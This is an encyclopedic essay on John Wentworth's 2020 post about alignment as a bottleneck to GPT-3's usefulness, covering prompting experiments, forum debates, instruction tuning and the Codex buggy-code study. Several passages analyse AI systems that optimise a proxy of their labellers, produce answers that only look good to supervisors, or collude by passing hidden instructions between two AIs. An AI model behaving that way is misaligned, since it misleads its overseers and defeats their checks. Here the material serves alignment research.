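# Wentworth's "Alignment as a Bottleneck to Usefulness of GPT-3"

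## GPT-3 in 2020 and the idea of alignment as translation

"Alignment as a Bottleneck to Usefulness of GPT-3" is a short essay that John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, posted on the forum LessWrong on 21 July 2020. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Wentworth thought that GPT-3's usefulness was mainly limited by its own ability in the short term, and that the difficulty of specifying tasks for such models would become the greater limit later. The essay applies his existing view of alignment to GPT-3. He had published that view in March 2020, two months before OpenAI announced the model.

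### GPT-3 and its prompts

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that produces text. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), it has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), ten times as many as any earlier model of comparable design. The training data was 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the text came from web pages, and much of the rest came from books and Wikipedia. OpenAI trained the model only to predict the next token from the text before it. The model generates a paragraph by repeating this prediction and adding each new token to the end of the text. A model with only this training is called a base model.

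The prompt is the text a person supplies. For GPT-3, the prompt and its continuation together could be at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words.

A base model has no separate channel for instructions. The user's text is the start of a document, and the model outputs a likely continuation. If the prompt is only a question about the capital of France, the model might well answer it. But many documents that contain such a question are quizzes or exam papers, where the next line is another question. Four more questions about capitals would therefore be a good prediction, but useless to someone who wanted the answer.

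OpenAI's own researchers ran into this. When they gave GPT-3 the opening sentence of a news story, the model often continued as though the sentence were a tweet, and produced replies and follow-up tweets. They got news articles by putting three earlier articles in front of the new headline. Something similar happened on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word is wanted, so the model also gives weight to longer continuations that would be fine as prose. Brown and colleagues recast the test as fill-in-the-blank, with worked examples in the prompt, and accuracy rose to 86.4%, from 76.2% without examples. (With only one example it fell to 72.5%, so the method had its quirks.)

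### A worked case: addition

Few-shot prompting means putting worked examples in the prompt. It doesn't change the model. Zero-shot prompting gives no examples, and one-shot prompting gives one. In OpenAI's tests of two-digit addition, a zero-shot prompt read "Q: What is 98 plus 45? A:" and the model continued from there. A few-shot prompt puts solved sums before the same question, for example "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124. Q: What is 31 plus 17? A: 48. Q: What is 98 plus 45? A:", though the actual prompts contained fifty solved sums.

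The researchers generated 2,000 random problems for each number of digits and counted only exactly correct answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives these accuracies for the full-sized GPT-3:

| Addition of | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-digit numbers | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| three-digit numbers | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| four-digit numbers | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
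| five-digit numbers | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |

In two-digit addition, a single example removes nearly all the errors. The network is the same with and without the example, so an inability to add cannot explain the 23 percentage points of accuracy missing without it. The zero-shot prompt gave too little information about what should come next. With three digits, the examples more than double the accuracy but still leave about one sum in five wrong. With five digits, fifty examples leave more than nine in ten wrong, and it is hard to believe that these errors remain because the prompt failed to make clear that addition was wanted.

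GPT-3 probably did not get its correct answers by memorising them. The researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in their test and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests a faulty procedure rather than a missing memorised answer. Accuracy also depended heavily on model size. In the few-shot setting, the next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of the two-digit sums right and fewer than a tenth of the problems on every harder arithmetic task.

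The table only roughly separates bad specification (the gap between the zero-shot and few-shot columns) from missing ability (the gap between few-shot and 100%). Brown and colleagues left open whether examples help a model recognise a task from its training or let it learn something new on the spot. If it learns something new, the examples add ability too. The few-shot scores are also better read as a lower bound on what GPT-3 could do. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who experimented heavily with the model, complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that poor prompts and the way GPT-3 cuts text into tokens had lowered its benchmark scores, especially in arithmetic.

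Other tasks in the same paper show both patterns more clearly. Accuracy at removing stray punctuation inserted between the letters of a word rose from 8% with no examples to 67% with a hundred. Accuracy at reversing a word spelled backwards stayed below half a percent however many examples the prompt held. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about chance, and the researchers tried several phrasings without success. A failed prompt does not by itself show whether the model could not do the task or nobody had found the right prompt.

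### What using GPT-3 was like in July 2020

Few people could try GPT-3. OpenAI chose who could use its interface, where a user typed some text and received a continuation. Marcus and Davis reported 157 tests from August 2020 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, but a colleague ran the tests for them because OpenAI had refused them access.

Those who did have access swapped prompts, and one exchange became fairly well known. Kevin Lacker, in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (July 2020), found that the model gave straight answers to absurd questions. It correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but it also answered that his foot has two and the sun has one. Lacker took this to mean that GPT-3 could not quite call a question nonsense. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that "it's all about the prelude before the conversation", since the model was completing a text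 about an AI and nothing in Lacker's text indicated that this AI would object to silly questions. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* recounts that Cammarata added a few lines describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real", along with two examples of nonsense questions. This worked, though he said that he had not tried many prompts and might have been lucky.

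So the failure, which had seemed to come from the model itself, was at least partly due to the prompt. Only someone with a feel for how the model continues text could see this.

### Interfaces, and why they might be scarce

Wentworth had already written about this kind of skilled go-between in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, using an example from the design writer Don Norman. Norman's refrigerator had one control labeled for the freezer and another for the fresh food, which suggested that the two temperatures could be set independently. But the refrigerator had only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so turning either control changed both temperatures. The structure of the machine differed from the structure of what its owner wanted. Wentworth calls any tool or method that translates between two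 such structures an interface.

A better label might be enough for a refrigerator, but for contract law or a computer, people have to serve as the interface. Wentworth's examples include tax accountants, lobbyists and software engineers, whose main job, he says, is to turn what people want into a language that a computer can use. All these people are expensive to hire, and he infers from this that interfaces to complicated systems are scarce. The inference is a bit quick, since lawyers and engineers are also paid for judgement and for taking responsibility. His anecdotes do lend it some support. He once watched a designer and an engineer argue for half an hour over an instruction to put one item at the top of a web page and leave the rest alone. The designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down, so the same words described two different changes.

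The essay already contains the economic claim Wentworth later made about language models. He argued that the difficulty of telling computers what we want holds back the economy, and that anything that eases this constraint will be very valuable.

### Alignment as translation

*Alignment as Translation*, which Wentworth posted on 19 March 2020, turns this into an account of the alignment problem. It starts from two constraints on software, computing power and information about the world, both of which get cheaper every year. Wentworth asks what happens as their prices approach zero. In the limit, software would have a microscopically detailed model of the physical world and could answer any question put to that model. Special-purpose programs would approach the same limit, so the argument does not depend on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human thought.

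Wentworth says the main obstacle to getting what we want would then be the lack of a way to say what it is. People want things that are defined in terms of trees, cats and other people. A model of the world at the level of molecules and fields has no built-in notion of any of these, and does not need one to predict accurately. Somebody or something has to translate what people want into the model's terms, and Wentworth regards this as the central problem of alignment.

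One commenter objected that a real AI would surely develop concepts at many levels, as people do. Wentworth agreed that systems with limited resources often would. But translating into an AI's high-level concepts is easier only to the extent that they resemble ours, and he saw no general reason to count on that. The objection is stronger for a model like GPT-3 than for the all-knowing physics simulator in his thought experiment, because GPT-3 learned from human writing, in which "tree" is an ordinary word. GPT-3 may well already have the concept, in which case the remaining task is to pick it out.

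He then goes through five ways in which the translation might get done, illustrating them with the problem of getting from English to Korean.

People can do the translation by hand, as programmers now do. This is slow and error-prone, and Wentworth does not think so-called high-level programming languages help much, since a language like Python has no built-in concept of an oak tree. People could also work with much better tools, the equivalent of a dictionary and a grammar checker. Wentworth doubts this approach because building the tools would require theoretical breakthroughs, such as a formal definition of "tree" in terms of low-level observations, and anyone who had those breakthroughs would probably have easier options than creating a new programming language.

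Teaching by example is closer to ordinary machine learning. The teacher points at trees, says "tree", and hopes the learner works out the rest. Wentworth objects that the learner has to generalise from the examples somehow, and nothing guarantees that it will do so in a way a human would find natural. The Korean speakers in his analogy do not even know that they are having a language lesson. The rule for generalising is itself a specification of how to translate, and probably a poor one. He adds that programming by example has a bad record for reliability. GPT-3's addition scores, published two months later, weaken his objection somewhat, since a single solved sum was enough to convey "add these two-digit numbers" almost perfectly. But addition is an easy case, because textbooks are full of it and few other rules fit the examples.

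One could instead use incentives and train a system by reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and receives a reward when they turn out well. In the analogy, we give the Korean speakers no instructions and pay them whenever they happen to produce a correct translation. But then we need a way to tell whether a translation is correct. Wentworth argues that choosing what to reward is "not any easier than specifying what-we-want to begin with"; we have replaced the problem of translating English into Korean with that of translating English into incentives.

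This objection matters most for what came later, because training on human feedback takes exactly this route. Wentworth does not rule it out, and he suggests a trick himself, in which one group translates into Korean, another translates back, and both get paid if the result matches the original. A commenter pointed out that this could fail with two AI systems, because the one meant to act on the instructions might just write them down somewhere for the other to copy back. Wentworth grants that specifying incentives could in principle be easier than specifying the task, but says he has seen no compelling evidence that it is. It might be easier where people can recognise good work that they could not have described in advance, but in expert work, as Wentworth argues in his essay on interfaces, a client often cannot tell a good job from a sloppy one.

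The remaining option is to have the AI do the translating, which Wentworth expects will happen eventually. This would make the problem much smaller, because instead of translating every wish, we would need to translate only one request, equivalent to "please learn this language", and the AI could learn the rest from examples. But we would have to translate that request correctly without the AI's help, because until the AI has it, it has no specification of what help would be.

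### How much is 95% worth?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter on alignment, replied in the comments. He said that if the danger was only that an AI might misunderstand a request, people would presumably notice it doing something odd and turn it off. Wentworth answered that a sufficiently powerful system could make large, irreversible changes before anyone had time to react, whether or not it was pursuing a goal of its own. He compared it to a confusing control panel in a nuclear silo. Shah proposed making the AI slow and its actions reversible, which he guessed would eliminate about 95% of the problems. People could start with simple tasks that are quick to check, and remove the supervision as their trust grew. He thought this would make the AI less competitive, but not by very much.

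Wentworth thought slowness would be a major drawback, since "slow" here means slow enough for a person to double-check. More fundamentally, he disagreed about the value of a partial solution. He expected that solving 95% of the problems would yield less than 10% of the value, and maybe less than 1%, because most of the value lies in the long tail of rare and awkward cases. He cited his experience trying to automate things in industry to support the economic part of this claim. He thought the same was true of risk, because solving most of the problems would not make anyone much safer if the remaining 5% were deadly and too rare to show up in testing.

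The figures can be compatible if a job has many steps. Neither man offered a model, but a crude one is a job with fifty steps, each of which goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The whole job then comes out right about 8% of the time.

Shah agreed that most of the value is usually in the tail, but he hoped to get there in stages. A system that handles 95% of the problems could help design one that handles 99%, and so on until little risk remains. Wentworth doubted that the steps would be so large. A product with a tenth of the value might help its makers get from 95% to 96%, which might bring the value to 15%, which might get them to 96.5%, and they might never get near the end of the tail. In the fifty-step job, going from 95% to 99% per step raises the success rate from 8% to about 61%, while going from 95% to 96% raises it only to 13%. The outcome therefore depends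 heavily on how much each round of improvement achieves, and neither of them had data on that.

They also disagreed about where the improvement would come from. Wentworth argued that if our data specify what people want to within 5%, no clever processing of the same data will reduce the error, so we need a new source of truth. Shah's source was trial and error. One would run the system, see whether it did what one wanted, and unplug it and start again if it went badly wrong. Wentworth answered that the cases one most needs to learn from are rare by definition, so trial and error will supply very few of them, and that a bad translation can look fine until it reaches a case where it fails. Shah allowed that the world might be like that. His intuition was that it is not, but he wrote, "I don't have any good arguments for it". Wentworth thought the step-by-step strategy worth trying, provided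 nobody relied on it too heavily without a reliable way to check that it was working.

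## The post of July 2020 and the replies to it

Wentworth opens the post by saying that GPT-3 can add, but "it takes a little poking and prodding" before it does. He says the same of anagrams, spelling correction and translation. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt helps. He calls this "the quintessential alignment problem" because a person has to turn what they want into a specification that an AI can use. This is the translation problem from his March essay, applied to a real AI system.

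OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate human writing, so a user who wants a particular text from it should write the beginning of a document that a human author would probably have continued with that text. If the model predicts human writing well enough, it will then generate what the user wanted. Aligning GPT-3 therefore means designing prompts. Wentworth thought few-shot prompting was a rather primitive way to do this. People had already found cleverer ones, such as making the prompt look like the work of a smart writer or including lines that got GPT-3 to object to nonsense questions, and he expected many more over the next month or so.

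### Telling alignment from capability

Bad output can come from the prompt or the model, and Wentworth defines alignment and capability to reflect this. Alignment is mainly about the prompt, and depends on whether human writing that started with it would be likely to contain what the user wants. Capability is mainly about the model, and depends on how well its text matches real human writing. He deliberately defined alignment without reference to how GPT-3 works. A prompt that would have led human authors to the right answer is therefore a good prompt even if GPT-3 gets the answer wrong, and it should work with a better predictor.

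John Maxwell, who argued with Wentworth at length in the comments, worried that "alignment" would come to mean any gap between the system we have and the system we want. He gave the example of training a classifier to sort words into things people like and things they dislike, and having it perform badly. He could imagine people on the forum calling this a failure to solve the alignment problem, even if the cause was that the numerical representation of each word was too crude, and a richer one fixed it.

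Wentworth replied that he had worded the post to avoid this, and gave a test. A failure is not an alignment failure if a system with better general-purpose predictive power would not have it. When people train a system to predict something, the alignment question is whether that target matches what they want. By this test, the failure of Maxwell's classifier is not an alignment failure, since a richer representation of words improves predictive power.

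GPT-3's failure at long addition is clearly one of capability. Wentworth says that GPT-3 does not understand long addition however good the prompt is, and that some later model with more predictive power should manage it.

One solved example removed nearly all of GPT-3's errors on two-digit sums, and Wentworth treats those errors as an alignment problem. But people who write "Q: What is 98 plus 45? A:" mostly go on to write 143. A perfect predictor of human writing would therefore answer the bare question correctly, so by the test these errors are a failure of capability. Either a better prompt or a better model would fix them. By the same test, a failure is clearly misalignment only if a perfect predictor would still make it. For example, GPT-3 continued the opening of a news story as though it were a tweet, and many real tweets do begin that way.

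One commenter doubted that GPT-3 had an internal model of addition. He thought such a model would be surprising in a network of its type, and he pointed to a post by the blogger nostalgebraist, who also seemed sceptical. The reply was that GPT-3 could not do long addition but handled one- and two-digit sums well enough to have "some idea of what we're gesturing at". That is probably enough for the argument, which would be undermined only if the solved examples had taught GPT-3 to add, rather than shown it that addition was wanted. OpenAI's tests had not settled which of these the examples did.

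### Which limit binds, and when

Wentworth then asks whether alignment or capability does more to limit the value people get from models like GPT-3. In the short term, capability seemed to him "still pretty obviously the main bottleneck". GPT-3 had a limited working memory and a limited understanding of the world. He suggests that with careful prompts it might already do a few paid jobs consistently, such as writing advertising copy and editing prose.

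He expected this to change because he expected capability to improve faster than alignment. He thought it was clear how to increase capability, and that continuing along the same path would soon make models good enough to be worth money on a wide range of problems. He saw no comparable path for alignment. Few people were researching how to write prompts, so some easy progress was probably available, but he thought it was largely unclear how hard the rest of the problem would be.

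This is a forecast about two rates of progress, and the evidence for one of them is thin. Hardly anyone has worked on alignment, but that is weak evidence of how fast it will progress once people do, and Wentworth predicts that they will. He argues that GPT-3 is right on the borderline where a better prompt might earn somebody money. He therefore expects economic pressure for alignment for the first time, with people making money from tricks that get models to do what users want.

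He expects those early tricks to barely work, like the methods that he says most of the economy runs on. Attention will shift to reliable methods only later, when people have dealt with the easy problems and most of the remaining value lies in the long tail of awkward cases. He can therefore predict a rush of investment and still expect alignment to become the tighter limit. This argument depends on the claim about long tails that he had pressed on Rohin Shah in March, and if the tail holds less value than he thinks, the early tricks may be enough.

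### Asking for what nobody has written

Wentworth also predicts that alignment will become a much harder bottleneck once GPT-style models begin to surpass human ability in some domains, because it is hard to get a model that imitates people to do things people cannot do.

Wentworth's example is a cheap fusion power generator. The user needs a prompt that, in human writing, would be followed by a workable explanation of one. Asking directly is unpromising, because people who claim to have such an explanation are generally cranks, and a model that imitated them faithfully would produce similar writing. A subtler prompt might look like a reference work, with entries explaining how the electric motor, the radio antenna and the water pump work, followed by an empty entry for the fusion generator. Wentworth thinks that could plausibly work, but it could also produce science-fiction technobabble,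 if that is what would most likely fill the gap in a document written today. He expects finding the right prompt to remain difficult even if the model has everything it needs to design the generator.

Maxwell asked why anyone should expect an imitator of humans to exceed human ability. Wentworth answered that a GPT-style model should at least be able to do many things that different people can do but no single person can, such as translating fluently between more languages than any one person speaks. Another commenter gave the example of getting GPT-3 to write a Japanese poem about a fictional ancient language model, translate it into Chinese, Hungarian and Swahili, and add notes on style and history to the translations. GPT-3 did better when the prompt presented the work as a collaboration between several people.

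The poem shows breadth, and it shows that imitation hardly limits breadth, since a prompt can describe a team. The fusion generator, however, requires knowledge that no team has. Maxwell guessed that training might incidentally give a model some superhuman knowledge and then teach it to hide whatever human authors would not know. He thought this would be easy to mitigate, because OpenAI could give more weight to reliable textbooks, or edit the training text so that "we don't yet know" became "a topic for a more advanced textbook". A user could also open the prompt with the letterhead of a university press release announcing a discovery. As a joke, he suggested a prompt reporting what a new AI aligned with human values had to say. Wentworth did not go through these proposals, though his fusion example is an adequate reply to the press release idea, since a model can imitate a press release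 without having made the discovery. The suggestions about changing the training data got no real answer.

### First reactions

Shah summarised the post under forecasting in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #110*, after Wentworth had approved a draft in the comments. Shah treated capability as the main limit for the immediate future and alignment as a limit that would arrive soon. He wrote that the general point "seems clearly correct and worth pointing out". He expected people to put much more work into writing prompts, or into whatever replaced them as the way to point a model at a task. His endorsement added no new evidence, but it shows that a researcher who had disputed much of the March essay found its application to GPT-3 uncontroversial.

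Other commenters also doubted that prompts would last. One quoted Nick Cammarata's view that people should be programming these models by manipulating their hidden layers (the internal stages of the network's computation), and that prompts were a stand-in until they could. This commenter guessed that OpenAI would find a much better way to interface with GPT-3 within a year. Another expected a range of interfaces, with prompts at one end because anybody can use them, and fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) at the other. In between there might be models that turn a person's rough prompt into a better one.

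A reply defended prompts, arguing that they carry over to new models because they depend only on how people write. The next model's hidden layers would presumably be different, so anyone who steered a model through them would have to start again with each release. The reply agreed that OpenAI would probably come up with some tricks over the next year or so.

### Examples, feedback and the README

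Maxwell went furthest in this direction. He argued that text completion was a detail of the interface OpenAI had chosen to offer for GPT-3, and that there was no particular reason to expect it of GPT-4 or GPT-5. OpenAI could let users supply a list of inputs with the right outputs and have the model predict the output for a new input. He expected this to beat anything people could achieve by adjusting prompts if OpenAI made it a dedicated engineering effort, working on the system's internals where necessary and collecting user feedback on which outputs were correct for many different problems. He was frustrated that a forum concerned with the fate of humanity was being distracted by an "alignment problem" that OpenAI could probably solve with a few months' work.

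Wentworth replied that programming by example is a bad interface. He argued that good tools already existed for problems that people can easily express as pairs of inputs and outputs, and that the interesting problems were the ones they can't easily express that way.

Maxwell thought this took too narrow a view of what a pair could be. The input might be a software project's README, which describes what the program does, and the output the project's code. A system that learned to produce the code from the README would automate most software development, and would come fairly close to a machine that does what one means. Wentworth replied that giving a programmer a written specification and waiting for the finished program is a well-known way to run a project that developers generally agree works very badly. Maxwell said this is because programmers are slow and expensive. If a complete program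 costs nothing to generate, the client can look at it, change the README and try again.

This is a good point, and Wentworth never answered it. His evidence that interfaces are scarce came from settings where every attempt took somebody a day's work. He might have repeated what he told Shah in March, that trial and error reveals few of the rare failures that matter most. But that argument is about reliability, and a client who can easily try again is already much better off. Wentworth also replied as though Maxwell had proposed only example pairs, and did not separately address the idea of collecting users' feedback, even though people can often judge an output they could not have written.

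### What a system learns from labels

Wentworth's main reply was about a different problem, aligning very powerful systems with human values. Maxwell had claimed that GPT-3 undermined an old argument for AI risk, that human values are too complex for a machine to acquire easily. Wentworth accepted that a good predictor can represent human values somewhere. A sufficiently detailed physical model of some humans contains all the information about what they value, but the hard part is pointing to those values inside the model.

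Maxwell didn't see why pointing should be so hard. In transfer learning, engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another with a little more data. A network that has learned to tell many animals apart but has never seen a koala already has most of what it needs to characterise one, and it can learn the rest from some labelled pictures. Maxwell thought finding human values might be trickier, but only in degree.

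Wentworth generally agreed about the difference in degree, but he thought that both cases would go wrong in the same way, because training a system to predict labels rewards it for learning what produces them. Suppose that the person labelling the photographs always mistakes a blurry wombat for a koala. A system that models the labeller, including this mistake, will predict those labels correctly and score higher than one that uses the correct concept of a koala. A network with little computing power may have to use the concept "koala" because modelling the labeller takes too much computation, and then its users get what they wanted. With enough computing power, the network will model the labeller instead. Wentworth's limiting case is a system that does ideal probabilistic reasoning over a model of low-level physics, which would predict better than anything else and would treat a label as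 one more physical event with causes.

If the label is "koala", the damage is that the system counts a few wombats as koalas. If the label is "human values satisfied", the system learns whatever leads people to apply that label, and anyone who then optimises for it is optimising for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they wanted.

Maxwell proposed several remedies. Where two models fit the data equally well, the system could look for cases where they differ and ask a person about those. It could keep a varied collection of models, or act only in ways that are acceptable under all of them. Wentworth thought that Maxwell had missed the point. "The data fully determines what we're asking for", he wrote, and what we are asking for is the proxy. Wentworth is right that the extra questions would not solve this, because the same fallible person answers them. The cautious policy is harder to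 dismiss, since the system could use the ordinary concept of a koala as a check if its collection still included that concept. Wentworth objected that training for prediction alone would eventually discard the concept, and that any rule people invented to keep it might fail at some unknown point as hardware improved.

Maxwell also suggested asking what a committee of famous moral philosophers would endorse. Wentworth called that a proxy too. Maxwell replied that a benevolent human's judgements are also a proxy, and accused him of rejecting a good solution because it wasn't perfect. Wentworth said that he would not let even a benevolent human launch nuclear weapons without a second key. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter argued that the worry had always been about getting a powerful agent to act on human values, which is a different task from predicting them. Maxwell answered that whoever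 solves the prediction task can probably use the solution to create a reward for training the agent.

As the exchange grew heated, Maxwell complained that whenever he showed how to extend a bridge, Wentworth announced that it also had to carry heavy trucks. Another commenter took Wentworth's side rather sharply, but Wentworth said that Maxwell had "correctly pointed out a lot of seeming-inconsistencies" in his explanations. He admitted that he had not properly separated the short term from the long term. He thought some of Maxwell's methods might work for a while on weak systems but was sure they would fail on powerful ones. He added that he did not really care about aligning GPT-3 except as a toy problem for more powerful AI or insofar as there was money in it.

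That hardly affects Maxwell's practical claim. The post is about how useful GPT-3 and its successors would be, and a system with unlimited computing power has little bearing on whether OpenAI could make them much easier to direct within a few months. Wentworth conceded that he had no idea when systems would abandon human concepts and could give only "an extreme upper bound". He had said at the outset that his main response needed its own post, and he soon took up the question in *Alignment By Default* (2020), which asks whether a powerful learner trained without labels would learn human values, and whether further training on labelled data would then pick out the values or the proxy. He gave ordinary progress in deep learning about a 10% chance of leading to aligned AI in this way, and thought it arguably a better bet than many more elaborate proposals.

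### The fusion generator that works

In Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (August 2020), the user gets past the obstacle the July post describes. He asks a future model, GPT-N, for a fusion generator he can build in his garage, and the design works. He shares the plans, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But the design can also easily be turned into a bomb, and he would have learned this from GPT-N if he had thought to ask. Eventually other people work it out, and anyone can then build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

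The scenario bears on Shah's suggestion in March that people could keep an AI's actions reversible. Nobody can take back published plans, and an AI that isn't allowed to share information is of little use. Wentworth also concludes that safety cannot depend on users asking the right questions, because people will want powerful AI precisely for problems too complicated for them to know what to ask.

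One commenter doubted that GPT-N would get that far, and expected any prompt about fusion to produce crank writing, fiction or the remark that nobody has yet built a working reactor. If the model did produce a design, the commenter argued, it would be only as careful as the people it imitates. If 99% of the people who invented such a reactor would notice the risk and keep quiet, an article that begins "To make a fusion reactor" would come from the careless 1%, and the prompt would make the model imitate them. Someone replied that labelling every training document with its year and subject could avoid the cranks and fiction, because a user could then ask for a peer-reviewed physics paper from 2040.

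Another commenter objected that of course nothing is inherently safe, and that an argument about risk should show how large the risk is. Wentworth replied with a story about an aeroplane, possibly the B-52, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, right next to each other. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake, until somebody put a little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. He argued that if a designer deals with a hazard, the dice are rolled once, but if the users must deal with it, they roll the dice every time. The objector answered that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technology, and that the rolls might become rare enough for their total number to stay limited. For example, if there are 100 accidents in the first year and the number halves every year, the total never reaches 200. Such a limit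 is less reassuring for warheads than for table saws, because each accident can do far more harm.

Commenters objected more than once that nothing in the story is misaligned, because GPT-N did what its user asked. This is the objection that matters most for Wentworth's use of the word "alignment". One commenter described the scenario as a dangerous technology spreading to everybody, which could end the world even after people had solved alignment. He would respond by keeping the model's weights private and controlling what users can do with it.

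The objection looks correct under the July post's definition, since the user wanted a design for a generator and the prompt produced one. Wentworth can resist the objection only if what a person wants includes what he would have asked for had he understood the consequences. The March essay's phrase "what we want" is loose enough to allow that. The choice of definition affects the remedy. Restricting access would keep the plans from a terrorist, but a well-meaning user with permission to use the model would still publish them. He needs a model that brings up the bomb without being asked.

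## Prompting, instruction tuning and human feedback, 2020 to early 2022

Wentworth had called few-shot prompting a rather primitive way to tell GPT-3 what to do, and he expected people to find better ones. They did, and at first shared them mostly on blogs and social media. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) drew on these tricks, tested two simple prompts of their own, and gave nearly the same rule for a good prompt as Wentworth had.

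### Better prompts

Their test was translation from French to English, on two of the smaller versions of GPT-3. They scored the results with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. One new prompt was just "French:", the sentence, and "English:" on the next line. The other introduced a masterful translator who "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". The larger of the two models, which probably has 13 billion parameters, got these scores:

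| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: ... English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

Both new prompts, used without examples, beat OpenAI's format with ten examples. This result is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had reported scores of 31.4 with one example and 38.3 with sixty-four, and neither new prompt reached 38.3. On the smaller model, the "French:" prompt without examples scored slightly below OpenAI's format with ten.

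With OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the model often didn't translate the sentence, but wrote another French sentence or a row of blanks, as if for a student to fill in. Adding one example to the "French:" prompt made the results worse, because the model treated the example as the start of a story and the new sentence as its next line.

Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples often help the model locate a task it has already learned rather than teach it anything new. This bears on the question OpenAI's tests had left open. Their conclusion is convincing for translation, since ten sentences are too few to learn French from, but translation was the only task they measured.

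Slightly later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger gain in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. The exact wording mattered. On MultiArith, "Let's think" gave 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing.

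These scores come from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. The original GPT-3 rose from 3.3% to only 19.0% on MultiArith, and its smaller versions hardly improved.

The added sentence partly makes up for GPT-3's small working memory, which Wentworth had listed as a limit on capability, so the gain is not all alignment, even though the network was the same with and without the sentence. Reynolds and McDonell had already explained why writing out steps should help. A model that must give its answer in the first token has only one pass through the network to work it out, whereas written steps serve as scratch paper. Wentworth's own test also suggests a limit on capability, as it did for two-digit sums, because a perfect predictor of human writing would not need the sentence.

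Working in steps doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In one of Reynolds and McDonell's examples, GPT-3 has to work out f(f(3)), where f(x) is x times x. It splits the problem into steps but arrives at 27 instead of 81.

### Ability that goes unused

Ajeya Cotra, in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), urged researchers to practise closing the gap between what a model could do for people and what it does. GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But when someone asked it about an illness, it imitated a random internet user, in what Cotra called "a strange improv game". Cotra wanted people to work on tasks like this that can't be scored automatically, and to find ways for non-experts to get expert-level work out of a model. Wentworth commented that this was exactly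 what he considered a prototypical alignment problem. He also expected any version of the project judged entirely by human feedback to fail, because it would produce answers that looked good to the supervisors without being good. He pointed again to clients and their lawyers, who have had a similar problem for centuries without a good solution. Cotra agreed about the danger, but thought the most impressive results would come from going beyond plain human feedback.

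OpenAI soon measured a gap of this kind in computer code. Codex is a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested it on short programming problems with automatic checks. For 30 of the problems, they wrote solutions with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each after three solved examples that were either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the difference grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

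This is a clearer case of misalignment, in Wentworth's sense, than anything in his post. A programmer who has made three mistakes is likely to make a fourth, so even a perfect predictor would write buggy code, and here better prediction made the result worse. Chen and colleagues similarly call a model misaligned if it can produce the output the user wants, and can tell which output that is, but produces a different one. They considered whether the prompts were just unfamiliar to the model, but thought this unlikely to explain much, since public code is full of such bugs.

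Rohin Shah liked the experiment, and wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that it captured what he expected of dangerous AI systems, which would know how to do what we want but not be motivated to do it. A commenter objected that a text predictor is supposed to continue buggy code with buggy code, and that skilled GPT-3 users know this and write their prompts accordingly. Shah answered, "I care whether it solves my problem". They hardly disagree under Wentworth's definition, because the fault is that the user has prompted for the wrong thing. But a programmer who does not know that his code has a subtle bug cannot be expected to write a better prompt, so in his case whoever trains the model has to fix the problem.

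### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training of a base model on instructions paired with good responses. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, applied it to a Google base model with 137 billion parameters and named the result FLAN. They took 62 existing datasets, covering tasks such as translation and judging whether a review is positive, and wrote ten templates for each that phrased the task as an instruction. They then sorted the datasets into twelve types of task. To find out whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general, they tested it on a type left out of its training, using a fresh copy of the model for each type they tested.

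With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 also had none, and on 10 when GPT-3 was given examples. The two had different base models, so it is fairer to compare FLAN with its own base model. Tuning improved performance on most datasets in that comparison too. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions, the model did much worse on new types of task.

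The exceptions fit Wentworth's picture rather well. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which are written as unfinished passages. A base model already continues text, so instructions had little to add. Tuning also made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new types of task, possibly because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. A model apparently needs a certain amount of capability before this kind of alignment helps.

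### How training on human feedback works

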